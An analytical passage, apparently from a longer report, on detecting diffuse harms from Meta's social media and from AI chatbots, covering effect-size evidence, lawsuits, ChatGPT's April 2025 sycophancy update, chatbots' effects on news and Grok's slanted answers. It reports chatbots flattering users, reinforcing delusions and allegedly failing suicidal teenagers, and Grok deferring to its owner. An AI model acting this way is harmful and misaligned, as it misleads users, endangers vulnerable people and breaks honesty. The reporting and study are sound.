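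Neither side could tell from its numbers what Instagram had caused, because the researchers had asked teenagers for their impressions and had no comparison group. An experiment could have provided better evidence, and Meta had started one. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook. School districts obtained documents about the project through their lawsuits against social media companies. People who had stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely and comparing themselves with others less, and Meta then ended the project.

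The school districts' filing also quotes staff who disagreed with that decision. One insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would make Meta look like the tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful. The filing alleges that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. In the company's account, reported in McGraw Hill's *Lawsuit Alleges Social Media Giants Buried Their Own Research*, the week-long test was a pilot for a study in which people would stay off the platforms for a month. Participants know they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it makes people miserable may expect to feel better and report that they do. Meta's researchers had tried to design the study so that these "expectation effects" would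 not distort the results, but the company says the pilot showed that the design had failed.

This objection is reasonable, and it applies to every experiment in which people knowingly quit social media, because nobody can give them a placebo. But it is a strange reason to keep the result private, since Meta could have published the pilot along with its doubts. When the filing appeared, the documents behind it were not public, and Meta asked the court to strike them, so outsiders could not judge how large the effect was or how serious the flaw was.

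Mercury's result would not have surprised economists who studied the subject. In a similar experiment, published in 2020 as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections and found a small improvement in well-being. They needed only Facebook's ordinary deactivation button to run it. The court filing therefore added more to public knowledge of Meta's conduct than to scientific knowledge of Facebook's effects.

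### How large the effect is

Allcott and colleagues estimated the improvement at 0.09 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from each other, and a change of 0.09 would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 people up about four places.

The best-known statistic on the sceptical side comes from *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, which Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published in 2019. They analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers in the United States and Britain. To avoid picking a convenient method, they ran thousands of combinations of defensible definitions of well-being and technology use, with different adjustments for other factors. Technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the differences in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06, and its negative association with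 well-being was weaker than that of wearing glasses.

Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, two American psychologists who think social media is a main cause of the rise in teenage depression, object that this average hides the harm because it combines social media with television and games, and girls with boys. Among girls, they put the correlation between social media use and poor mental health at around 0.15 to 0.2, which corresponds to about 2 to 4 per cent of the variation in girls' mental health. That is several times Orben and Przybylski's figure, but still modest.

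Because of poor measurement, the true correlation could be larger than the one surveys find. If teenagers' estimates of their own use have a correlation of 0.38 with their real use, and their errors are random, a true correlation of 0.16 would appear in a survey as 0.38 × 0.16, or about 0.06. But the errors may not be random. Unhappy teenagers might overestimate their time online, which would make the correlation look stronger than it is. They might also go online more because they are unhappy. More surveys of the same kind will not settle whether the errors are random or whether unhappiness leads to more use.

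Experiments and natural experiments avoid these problems, and their results are surprisingly close together:

| Study | Comparison | Change in mental health or well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | Adults who left Facebook for four weeks | 0.09 standard deviations better |
| Braghieri and colleagues, 2022 | US colleges before and after Facebook arrived | 0.085 worse |
| Ferguson, 2024 | Pooled results of 27 experiments | 0.09 better, not distinguishable from zero |
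| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | Adults who left Facebook for six weeks, not one | 0.06 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | The same for Instagram | 0.04 better |

Luca Braghieri and colleagues studied Facebook's effect on mental health without the company's cooperation. Facebook opened to one American college after another from 2004, when a national survey was already asking students about their mental health. The researchers compared answers from before and after Facebook arrived, using colleges still waiting for it as a comparison group. This design also captures effects on whole communities. Experiments on individuals could miss a benefit that everyone would get by quitting together, because someone who quits alone while all their friends stay online may feel left out.

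The 2025 figures came from the election project that Meta ran with academics. Their publication suggests that Meta does not suppress every unwelcome result, although it came more than four years after the experiment.

Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist who doubts that social media does much harm, therefore reports about the same average as the economists who believe they have found harm. They disagree more about what that average means. Ferguson treats 0.09 as too small to distinguish from nothing. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch reply that his average includes very short experiments, in which people may feel worse from something like withdrawal, and that the longer ones show a benefit.

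A small average effect can also matter in a large population. Suppose that 10 per cent of teenagers are depressed enough to need treatment. If social media made everyone's mood worse by 0.1 standard deviations, and moods follow a bell curve, the share would rise to nearly 12 per cent. In a country with 20 million teenagers, almost 400,000 more would need treatment. The average effect could also be small because most users are unaffected while a few are seriously harmed.

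The same arithmetic makes it hard to blame social media for the whole trend among American girls. If sadness follows a bell curve, a rise in the share of girls with persistent sadness from 36 to 57 per cent requires the average to shift by about half a standard deviation, five or six times the effect in these studies. Most participants in the studies were adults or college students, and most of the evidence is about Facebook. The effect of Instagram or TikTok on a girl of thirteen could therefore be larger, but nobody outside the companies has been able to run the experiment needed to find out.

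Official bodies have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population. Six months later the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, called for warning labels like those on cigarettes. He argued that in an emergency people cannot wait for perfect information, a position close to Henderson's on leaded petrol in 1925.

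### Verdicts, a settlement and age limits

American courts also acted before scientists agreed. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial. The judge refused a new trial in June. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within a week, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

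The verdict does not contradict the small average effects, because a jury decides whether a company harmed one person. Meta's answer, that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", applies better to populations than to Kaley. The appeals may depend instead on Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Because of that law, her lawyers blamed design features such as automatic play and endless feeds. But an endless feed holds people's attention only if the posts interest them, so the appeal courts may find it hard to separate design from content.

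A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. In August the judge in the New Mexico case, Bryan Biedscheid, added $567 million and compared Meta's platforms to factories whose pollution was psychological harm to children. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he ordered warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18 in the state. But he did not restrict endless feeds or automatic recommendations, because Meta's competitors use them too and restricting only Meta would damage its business. Meta said it would appeal.

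The largest case ended in a settlement. Four states began a trial against Meta in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, and eight days later Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. It admitted no wrongdoing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes for users under 18, including a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which a parent can lift. Like counts will be hidden, and teenagers will be able to choose a feed that does not use their personal data to select posts.

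About $5 billion of Meta's settlement depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar terms, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Meta will pay over ten years. Even if it owes the full sum, its annual payments will average less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue, which Newsday puts at $201 billion. Its shares rose slightly on the day of the settlement. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms were too mild.

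The settlement does create a new observer, an auditor whom Meta and the states will choose together. The auditor will have access to the company's raw data, internal documents and staff, which is more than Wagner or the academics of 2020 had. But Meta does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, and the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential, Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit group, told Bansal and Hendrix. The tobacco settlements of 1998, by contrast, made millions of documents public. Meta's settlement may have kept some evidence from coming out, because it ended a trial at which the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was likely to testify.

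Other cases continue. In May 2026 the four companies settled the first federal case brought by a school district, and the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) expects the next such trial in January 2027.

Some governments have gone further than the courts. On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring large platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. By mid-January, the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. France's National Assembly voted in January 2026 for a minimum age of 15.

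All this happened within about 15 years of Instagram's launch in 2010. By contrast, leaded petrol had been on sale in the United States for about fifty years when the EPA announced in 1973 that it would reduce the lead content. If social media does cause serious harm, this case counts against the argument about AI, because societies acted fairly quickly against companies that held most of the data and hosted much of the debate. The companies did not control newspapers, courts or national surveys, and their platforms evidently did not stop users from hearing the accusations. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 48 per cent of American teenagers said that social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age.

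### If the sceptics are right

Only 14 per cent of the teenagers in the same survey said social media had a mostly negative effect on them personally. They may be underestimating the harm to themselves, as smokers often did. Or they may have heard in the news that social media is ruining their generation, seen little sign of it in their own lives, and assumed it must be happening to others.

In that case societies are correcting the wrong thing, and the measures have drawbacks. Greene (2026) works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for privacy and free speech, and objects in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* that the settlement requires every user, including adults, to have their age estimated. Teenagers who want looser limits must ask their parents, who will in return learn a good deal about whom their children talk to online. A gay teenager with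 hostile parents might lose more from this than from an endless feed. Restrictions on one company may also do little, because teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another, as Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) points out. Meanwhile parents, schools and researchers would have less time for whatever did make so many girls unhappy.

The companies' control of the evidence makes this mistake harder to avoid. If Instagram is mostly harmless, Meta is best placed to prove it, but few people would now believe a reassuring study from Meta. Critics could point to Project Mercury, the emergency changes of 2020 or undisclosed ties among the scientists. When research loses its independence, a real harm can stay hidden, as it did for decades with lead, but a false accusation can also persist because nobody trusts the evidence against it.

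Australia's age limit offers a test that depends less on Meta. Researchers can use surveys and hospital records that the platforms do not hold to compare teenagers' mental health before and after December 2025, and to compare Australia with countries that set no limit. Hospital records of self-harm are a kind of physical trace, although doctors' habits of asking about it and recording it have changed. An effect as small as 0.09 standard deviations would be hard to see in these records. Many children also get around the rule, so if mental health does not improve, researchers will need to know how many children actually left the platforms, and the companies have the best data on that.

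## AI chatbots and users' mental health

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes every reply itself, in a private conversation, whereas Instagram mostly shows teenagers other people's posts, chosen by Meta's software. Since 2024, families have blamed chatbot conversations for suicides and delusions, and courts, legislatures and the companies have begun to respond. This correction is still under way, though one part of it took five days in April 2025.

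### The update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

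OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as the answer's correctness and safety. The April update added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

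The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. No test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some in-house experts who chatted with the model before its release said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to the experts' unease and released the update. A week later, it called this decision "the wrong call".

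Users noticed the problem within days. One person posted on Reddit that ChatGPT had praised a deliberately absurd plan to sell excrement on a stick and encouraged a $30,000 investment. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of ChatGPT supporting delusions and destructive ideas, and concern among AI experts and former technology executives. By 30 April, several journalists had contacted Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, about the problem. OpenAI had already decided on Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the hidden instructions given to the model with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

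OpenAI had not announced the update, so people recognised the change mainly by remembering how ChatGPT had talked the week before. They would have had no such clear baseline if the model had become slightly more flattering every month. OpenAI's published rules for its models also helped, because outsiders could see from them what the company had intended. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the rules had a section against sycophancy.

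The rollback removed only the sudden increase in flattery. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents later sued OpenAI, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. He had been using a version of GPT-4o much like the one OpenAI restored.

### Harms that users rate well

Experiments suggest that the A/B test correctly measured what users liked. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, and her colleagues, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The team then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one.

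Participants who talked to the flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured people's intentions right after a conversation and did not track whether friendships ended. Some participants may also have been right about their quarrels. But a company looking only at the ratings would have chosen the flattering model, even though it made people less willing to make peace.

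Suppose a company shows a new model to 1,000 users. The model gives 900 of them harmless compliments, talks 99 into a worse decision than they would have made alone, and encourages one person's delusion. All 1,000 may press the thumbs-up button, and the person with the delusion may press it most often. Collecting more ratings would only strengthen the company's mistaken belief that the model does no harm.

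OpenAI had also relied partly on users' approval both to train the April update and to test it, so the test was likely to repeat the mistake made in training. Chemists measuring lead had a similar problem when the acid they used to prepare a sample and the acid they used as a check both contained lead.

People can like a chatbot that harms them, just as smokers liked cigarettes. A survey of smokers' satisfaction in 1950 would not have revealed the link to lung cancer, which researchers had to find through hospital and death records. Detecting harm from chatbots requires similar evidence, such as whether users later fell out with friends or went to hospital, and chatbot companies don't normally have it.

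Popularity also makes the harm harder to remove once found. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. It did not withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. Some protesters described losing a friend. The model may indeed have comforted them, and a company that withdraws such a model risks losing them to a competitor.

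### Press reports and lawsuits

In the spring and summer of 2025, newspapers and magazines began to report on people who had developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. The *New York Times* reported on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT over three weeks. He came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that threatened internet security. He repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT assured him that it was. He stopped believing this after he described the idea to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which told him that it was almost certainly false.

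Brooks's escape supports the view that AI can help people notice the harms of AI. But a second chatbot is a useful check only if it doesn't share the first one's fault, and Cheng and her colleagues found sycophancy in all 11 models they tested. Brooks also put his question to Gemini without the weeks of conversation that had come before it.

Reporters could reconstruct his case because he had kept the whole conversation, which ran to thousands of pages. Chatbots leave an unusually good record. After a child's death, parents can often read every word a chatbot wrote on the child's phone, whereas a teenager can't replay the Instagram feed she saw last March. Individual conversations look damning, but no harm has shown up in the statistics yet. Tobacco was the opposite case, because its harm was clear in the statistics but nobody could prove what had killed a particular smoker. About 49,000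 people die by suicide in the United States each year. If chatbots caused 200 of those deaths, the increase would be smaller than the ordinary change from one year to the next.

A transcript can't show what someone would have done without the chatbot, since people may turn to one because they are already in despair. OpenAI has argued in the Raine case that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. His parents allege in their complaint that the company's own software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in.

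The first prominent lawsuit was against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue, as *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports. The case ended in a settlement in January 2026.

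Two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI on a single day in November 2025, claiming that the company had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025)). In February 2026 a San Francisco court combined twelve cases against the company (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). By December the combined proceeding, before Judge Ethan Schulman, had grown to 33 cases (Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)).

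Much depends on whether ChatGPT is legally a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, so the families call ChatGPT a product and OpenAI calls it a service. The courts had not settled the question by December 2026.

State governments also sued OpenAI in 2026, Florida in June and eight more states on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight complaints share long passages and mainly accuse the company of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They describe its sycophancy and its imitation of human emotion as ways of manipulating users and making them dependent. Most of their examples involve physical danger, such as encouragement of suicide or bad medical advice, but they also mention damage to critical thinking, a harm that is much more diffuse and harder to prove in court.

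Lawsuits can also force disclosure. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI about a week to hand over a man's chat logs to lawyers for his former girlfriend, who said he was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The tobacco cases suggest that the most informative documents would be internal ones, such as the warnings about GPT-4o that the plaintiffs allege. A settlement could keep those documents private, as Meta's may have done.

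### What OpenAI counted

The only large-scale estimates of how often users' conversations with chatbots show signs of mental health problems come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025. In a given week, about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same share, including some of the same people, seemed unusually attached to the chatbot emotionally, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

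The Decoder applied these shares to the roughly 800 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. The first share, 0.15%, comes to 1.2 million people, and the last to 560,000. Outsiders could not have produced either number on their own, because only OpenAI can search everyone's conversations. Nothing obliged OpenAI to publish the shares, and it deserves some credit for doing so.

OpenAI's figures are counts of people in trouble, and ChatGPT may have harmed few of them. In a US government survey for 2023, 1.4 per cent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. To estimate the harm, a researcher would need to know how the same people would have fared without ChatGPT, and the figures don't include that comparison.

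Small errors in detection can also change the figures a lot, as OpenAI explains, because the signs are so rare. Suppose that 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis and the software finds them all. If it also wrongly flags 7 of the other 9,993, the reported share will be double the true one.

In the same announcement, OpenAI says that a new version of GPT-5 gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer answers that broke its guidelines for these conversations. On difficult test conversations, outside clinicians found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI recruited the clinicians, wrote the guidelines and chose the conversations. The improvement is probably real, but nobody outside the company can say how large it is in ordinary use.

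It did not prevent every failure, if the complaint over Mathias Habib's death is accurate. Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, six months after the announcement. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), say he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT drew him into conversations about life as suffering. According to Focal News, the suit alleges that when he asked the chatbot whether he should kill himself, it did not end the conversation or alert anyone.

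Experiments have not settled whether chatbots harm the average user. In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of ChatGPT conversation for four weeks. People who used it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they had chosen how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. Researchers at Dartmouth College built a therapy chatbot and found that it reduced symptoms of depression much more than being on a waiting list did. Clinicians supervised it closely, so its success is weak evidence about ChatGPT, but it suggests that any harm comes from design and training, which companies can change.

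### New laws

California passed the best-known law on the subject in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind users they know are children, at least every three hours, to take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue. From July 2027, the companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Illinois had already banned using AI to provide therapy without a licensed professional.

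The federal government has investigated chatbot companies, but it has also tried to limit state AI laws. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. Two months later the White House drafted an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws; Senate Hearing on AI* (2025). The version President Trump signed in December called for a federal law to override many state rules, with an exemption for rules on child safety but not for those that protect adults from flattery.

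### Looking for harm in public posts

Researchers without access to private conversations can study what people say about AI in public. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used an AI model to pick out about 575,000 that described a harm or worry involving AI. The model sorted these into 12 categories, and about 14 per cent fell under psychological distress, which covers anxiety about AI and dependence on it as well as severe crises.

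The method found at least one harm missing from a standard expert list: grief when a company changes or withdraws an AI companion. Posts about it came in bursts. Satisfaction scores could not have revealed it either, because these users were complaining about losing a model they liked talking to.

The model sorted posts fairly accurately. Two researchers checked 50 posts it had labelled as harms and confirmed 35. The trends over time are less reliable, because the team chose the 1,000 Reddit communities with the highest share of such posts in May and June 2026 and then looked back at earlier posts. Communities chosen for having many complaints at the end of a period will tend to show complaints rising over that period. Rowe and colleagues also acknowledge that Reddit's users are younger, more male and more American than the public.

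A larger gap is harm that users don't recognise, because they won't post about it. Someone who believes ChatGPT has helped him discover new mathematics will post about the mathematics. His wife may post about the harm, but if he lives alone, there may be nobody to do so.

This observer was not very independent either. Four of the five researchers work at Google, the fifth did the research there as a student, and they used Google's Gemini to read the posts. There is no sign that this biased the results, and the team is releasing its summaries of the posts so that others can check them. But if Gemini tends to miss some kinds of harm, such as those it causes itself, everyone who uses the summaries will miss them too.

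Another approach is to collect press reports. The AI Incident Database had gathered 962 incidents by March 2025, and its founders hoped it would make AI safer, as crash records had made flying safer. However, official investigators examine aircraft accidents in detail, while the database depends mostly on journalists. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have a public response from the company involved. Because the press favours distinct events, the database is also more likely to record a suicide than small harms spread across many users, such as slightly worse quarrels.

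### Is this faster than lead and tobacco?

Societies have responded to chatbots much sooner than they did to tobacco or lead. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and California had a law regulating chatbots less than three years later. The US Surgeon General's report on smoking came fourteen years after the first strong studies, and the Environmental Protection Agency acted on leaded petrol almost fifty years after Yandell Henderson's warning. The companies' control of the data did not prevent a quick response to chatbots, because families had transcripts of the conversations and newspapers printed them.

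The early history of lead is a reason for caution. Bans on leaded petrol also quickly followed the highly visible New Jersey deaths of 1924, but they did nothing about the slow poisoning of the public, and the petrol was back on sale within two years.

The response to chatbots has so far also focused on the visible cases. Users noticed flattery when it was absurd and sudden, and the lawsuits are mostly about deaths and breakdowns. Cheng and her colleagues measured an effect that could reach far more users, in which people become a little surer of themselves and a little less willing to apologise. The people affected this way are pleased with the service and do not sue.

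Falling lead levels in children's blood eventually showed that the measures against lead had worked, but chatbots have no equivalent measurement. Outsiders can test how much a model flatters, as Cheng's team did, but only the companies can see their users' conversations. The reports that California will require from 2027 may not help much, since a rise in referrals to crisis services could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at detecting it.

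## AI assistants as a source of news

The public learned about delusions linked to chatbots, and the lawsuits over them, largely from newspapers and news sites, which the companies being sued did not own. Those companies will have more influence over what the public learns if people instead ask AI assistants for the news, or read only the AI summary above Google's search results.

Few people rely on assistants for news so far. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of people worldwide use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Only 1 per cent call AI their main source. Most of the growth is among young people, and use is highest among those who already follow the news closely and can compare the chatbot's version with others.

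Many more people get facts from AI without looking for news. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, describes a survey of nine countries in which 57 per cent of people had seen an AI-generated answer in a search engine during the previous week. The share who use AI to get information rose from 11 per cent in 2024 to 38 per cent in 2026. A parent who asks whether a companion chatbot is safe for a twelve-year-old is looking for information but would probably not call it news. For 64 per cent of people, the main attraction was speed and ease, while only 21 per cent said they used AI because it was more reliable than other sources. Competition between assistants may therefore improve their convenience more than their accuracy.

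AI can weaken the press as an observer by misstating its reports, drawing away the readers whose visits pay for reporting, or choosing which reports people see.

### Errors in relaying the news

The best-known test of accuracy is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its reporting where possible. The broadcasters' journalists judged 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion, and found at least one significant fault in 45 per cent.

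The most common problem was sourcing, such as a claim that the cited page did not support, which affected 31 per cent of answers. Significant inaccuracies affected 20 per cent, so many of these faults were not false statements. Gemini raised the average, with significant faults in 76 per cent of its answers against 30 to 37 per cent for the other three assistants. In one case it used a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as evidence that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute.

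Assistants did worst on subjects that were changing quickly or open to dispute. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant faults in 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar and 38 per cent of answers to "Is climate change getting better?", compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Questions about diffuse harms are usually more like the climate question than the World Cup one.

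The judges had an interest in the outcome, since assistants compete with broadcasters for an audience, and the study did not mark human-written answers for comparison. The assistants were also improving. When BBC journalists repeated their own earlier test, the share of answers with significant faults fell from 51 to 37 per cent. The EBU was still citing the 2025 study in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), although the companies had released newer models by then.

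An assistant's mistakes can also damage the broadcaster it cites. In separate BBC research, 42 per cent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

### Publishers' traffic and income

A newspaper that closes for lack of readers rarely reopens, so this harm is harder to correct than an error that developers can fix in the next model. The best evidence on readers comes from an experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited over 1,000 Americans to install a browser extension, which removed Google's AI summaries for a random group of them. Where a summary appeared, people clicked on ordinary links 39.8 per cent less often. They did not search more, stay longer on the pages they visited, or rate Google's results any better. The experiment lasted two weeks and covered all kinds of websites,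 so the effect on news sites could be larger or smaller.

The summaries link to their sources, but people rarely follow the links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults for a month and found that they clicked on a cited source in about 1 per cent of visits to a page with a summary.

Industry figures are consistent with the experiment, though they don't separate the effect of AI from other changes. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* that publishers' visits from Google Search fell by 40 per cent in a year, according to Chartbeat, a company that measures their traffic. Flynn and Fischer (2026) use a broader measure in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, reporting that traffic to top American news sites fell from about 68 million visits in November 2024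 to 47.6 million in August 2026. That comparison exaggerates the decline because it starts in the month of a presidential election.

Earlier Chartbeat data, in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), showed total page views falling by only 6 per cent between 2024 and 2025, as readers came directly or through email and apps instead of search engines. But over two years, small publishers lost 60 per cent of their visits from search engines, compared with 22 per cent for large ones. A national newspaper will probably still be able to investigate OpenAI, but a small local site may not survive to report changes at the town's schools.

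Fewer visits mean less advertising income and fewer chances to win subscribers. British regulators have proposed letting publishers forbid Google to use their articles in its summaries, but Agarwal and Sen point out that this may not bring readers back, because Google can still show a summary based on other sites. By contrast, magazines that refused cigarette advertising lost the tobacco companies' money but kept their readers.

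Some publishers now sell their articles to AI developers. The Associated Press and News Corp have agreements with OpenAI, so they have a financial reason not to offend it. News Corp's *Wall Street Journal* still reported in August 2025 on a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoia.

Google can also send readers back to publishers when it chooses. On the day of the American elections in November 2026, it showed live results and links to news stories in place of AI summaries. The click-through rate to news publishers rose from 2.6 to 6.3 per cent, according to *Google Search clicks to news publishers rose 8x on Election Day* (Goodwin, 2026). People want more news on election day anyway, so the change in page design explains only part of the rise.

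### Which sources the assistants use

An accurate answer can still mislead if it leaves out important reports. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, looked at which news outlets assistants cited and found no BBC reporting in the answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. IPPR (2026) attributes such gaps to developers favouring outlets they pay, using others' work for free, and leaving out those that block access. Publishers that block access are therefore partly responsible for their own absence. The mix of sources can also change suddenly.

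Outsiders can monitor this kind of selection by asking many assistants the same questions, as the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* (2026) does with ten assistants in Hungary. Outsiders see only the answers, so they may find that an outlet has stopped appearing in them without learning why.

### What assistants say about their makers

What an assistant selects and what it gets wrong matter most for correcting AI's own harms if they favour the developers. Rival papers could point to a newspaper's slanted coverage of its owner, because every reader would get the same article. Slant in an assistant would be harder to detect, because it answers each person privately and in different words. If it softened one in twenty of its answers about its developer, no single user would notice, and a tester might need to ask hundreds of times to be sure.

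The clearest cases of hidden instructions changing an assistant's answers involve Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users who had turned on the display of Grok's reasoning saw an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. The company again blamed an unauthorised change, and started publishing Grok's instructions.

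Musk has also intervened openly. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok instead named low birth rates, one of his own concerns. The *New York Times* used Grok's published instructions to compare successive versions on 41 political questions, and found that by 11 July the answers to more than half had moved to the right.

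Some of Grok's deference to Musk may have arisen without anyone ordering it. That same month the software developer Simon Willison showed that Grok sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and the Palestinians. He found no such order in its instructions. His best guess was that Grok looked up Musk's opinion because it had information that xAI made it and that Musk owned xAI. In November 2025 Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed manipulative questions.

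Outsiders caught these cases because the answers were absurd or because they could read Grok's instructions and reasoning. A company that trained a mild preference into its model would leave neither clue, so the known cases may be the clumsiest ones.

Governments can slant assistants more systematically. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics, and the Chinese models refused far more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. China requires its developers to keep certain political content out of their products.

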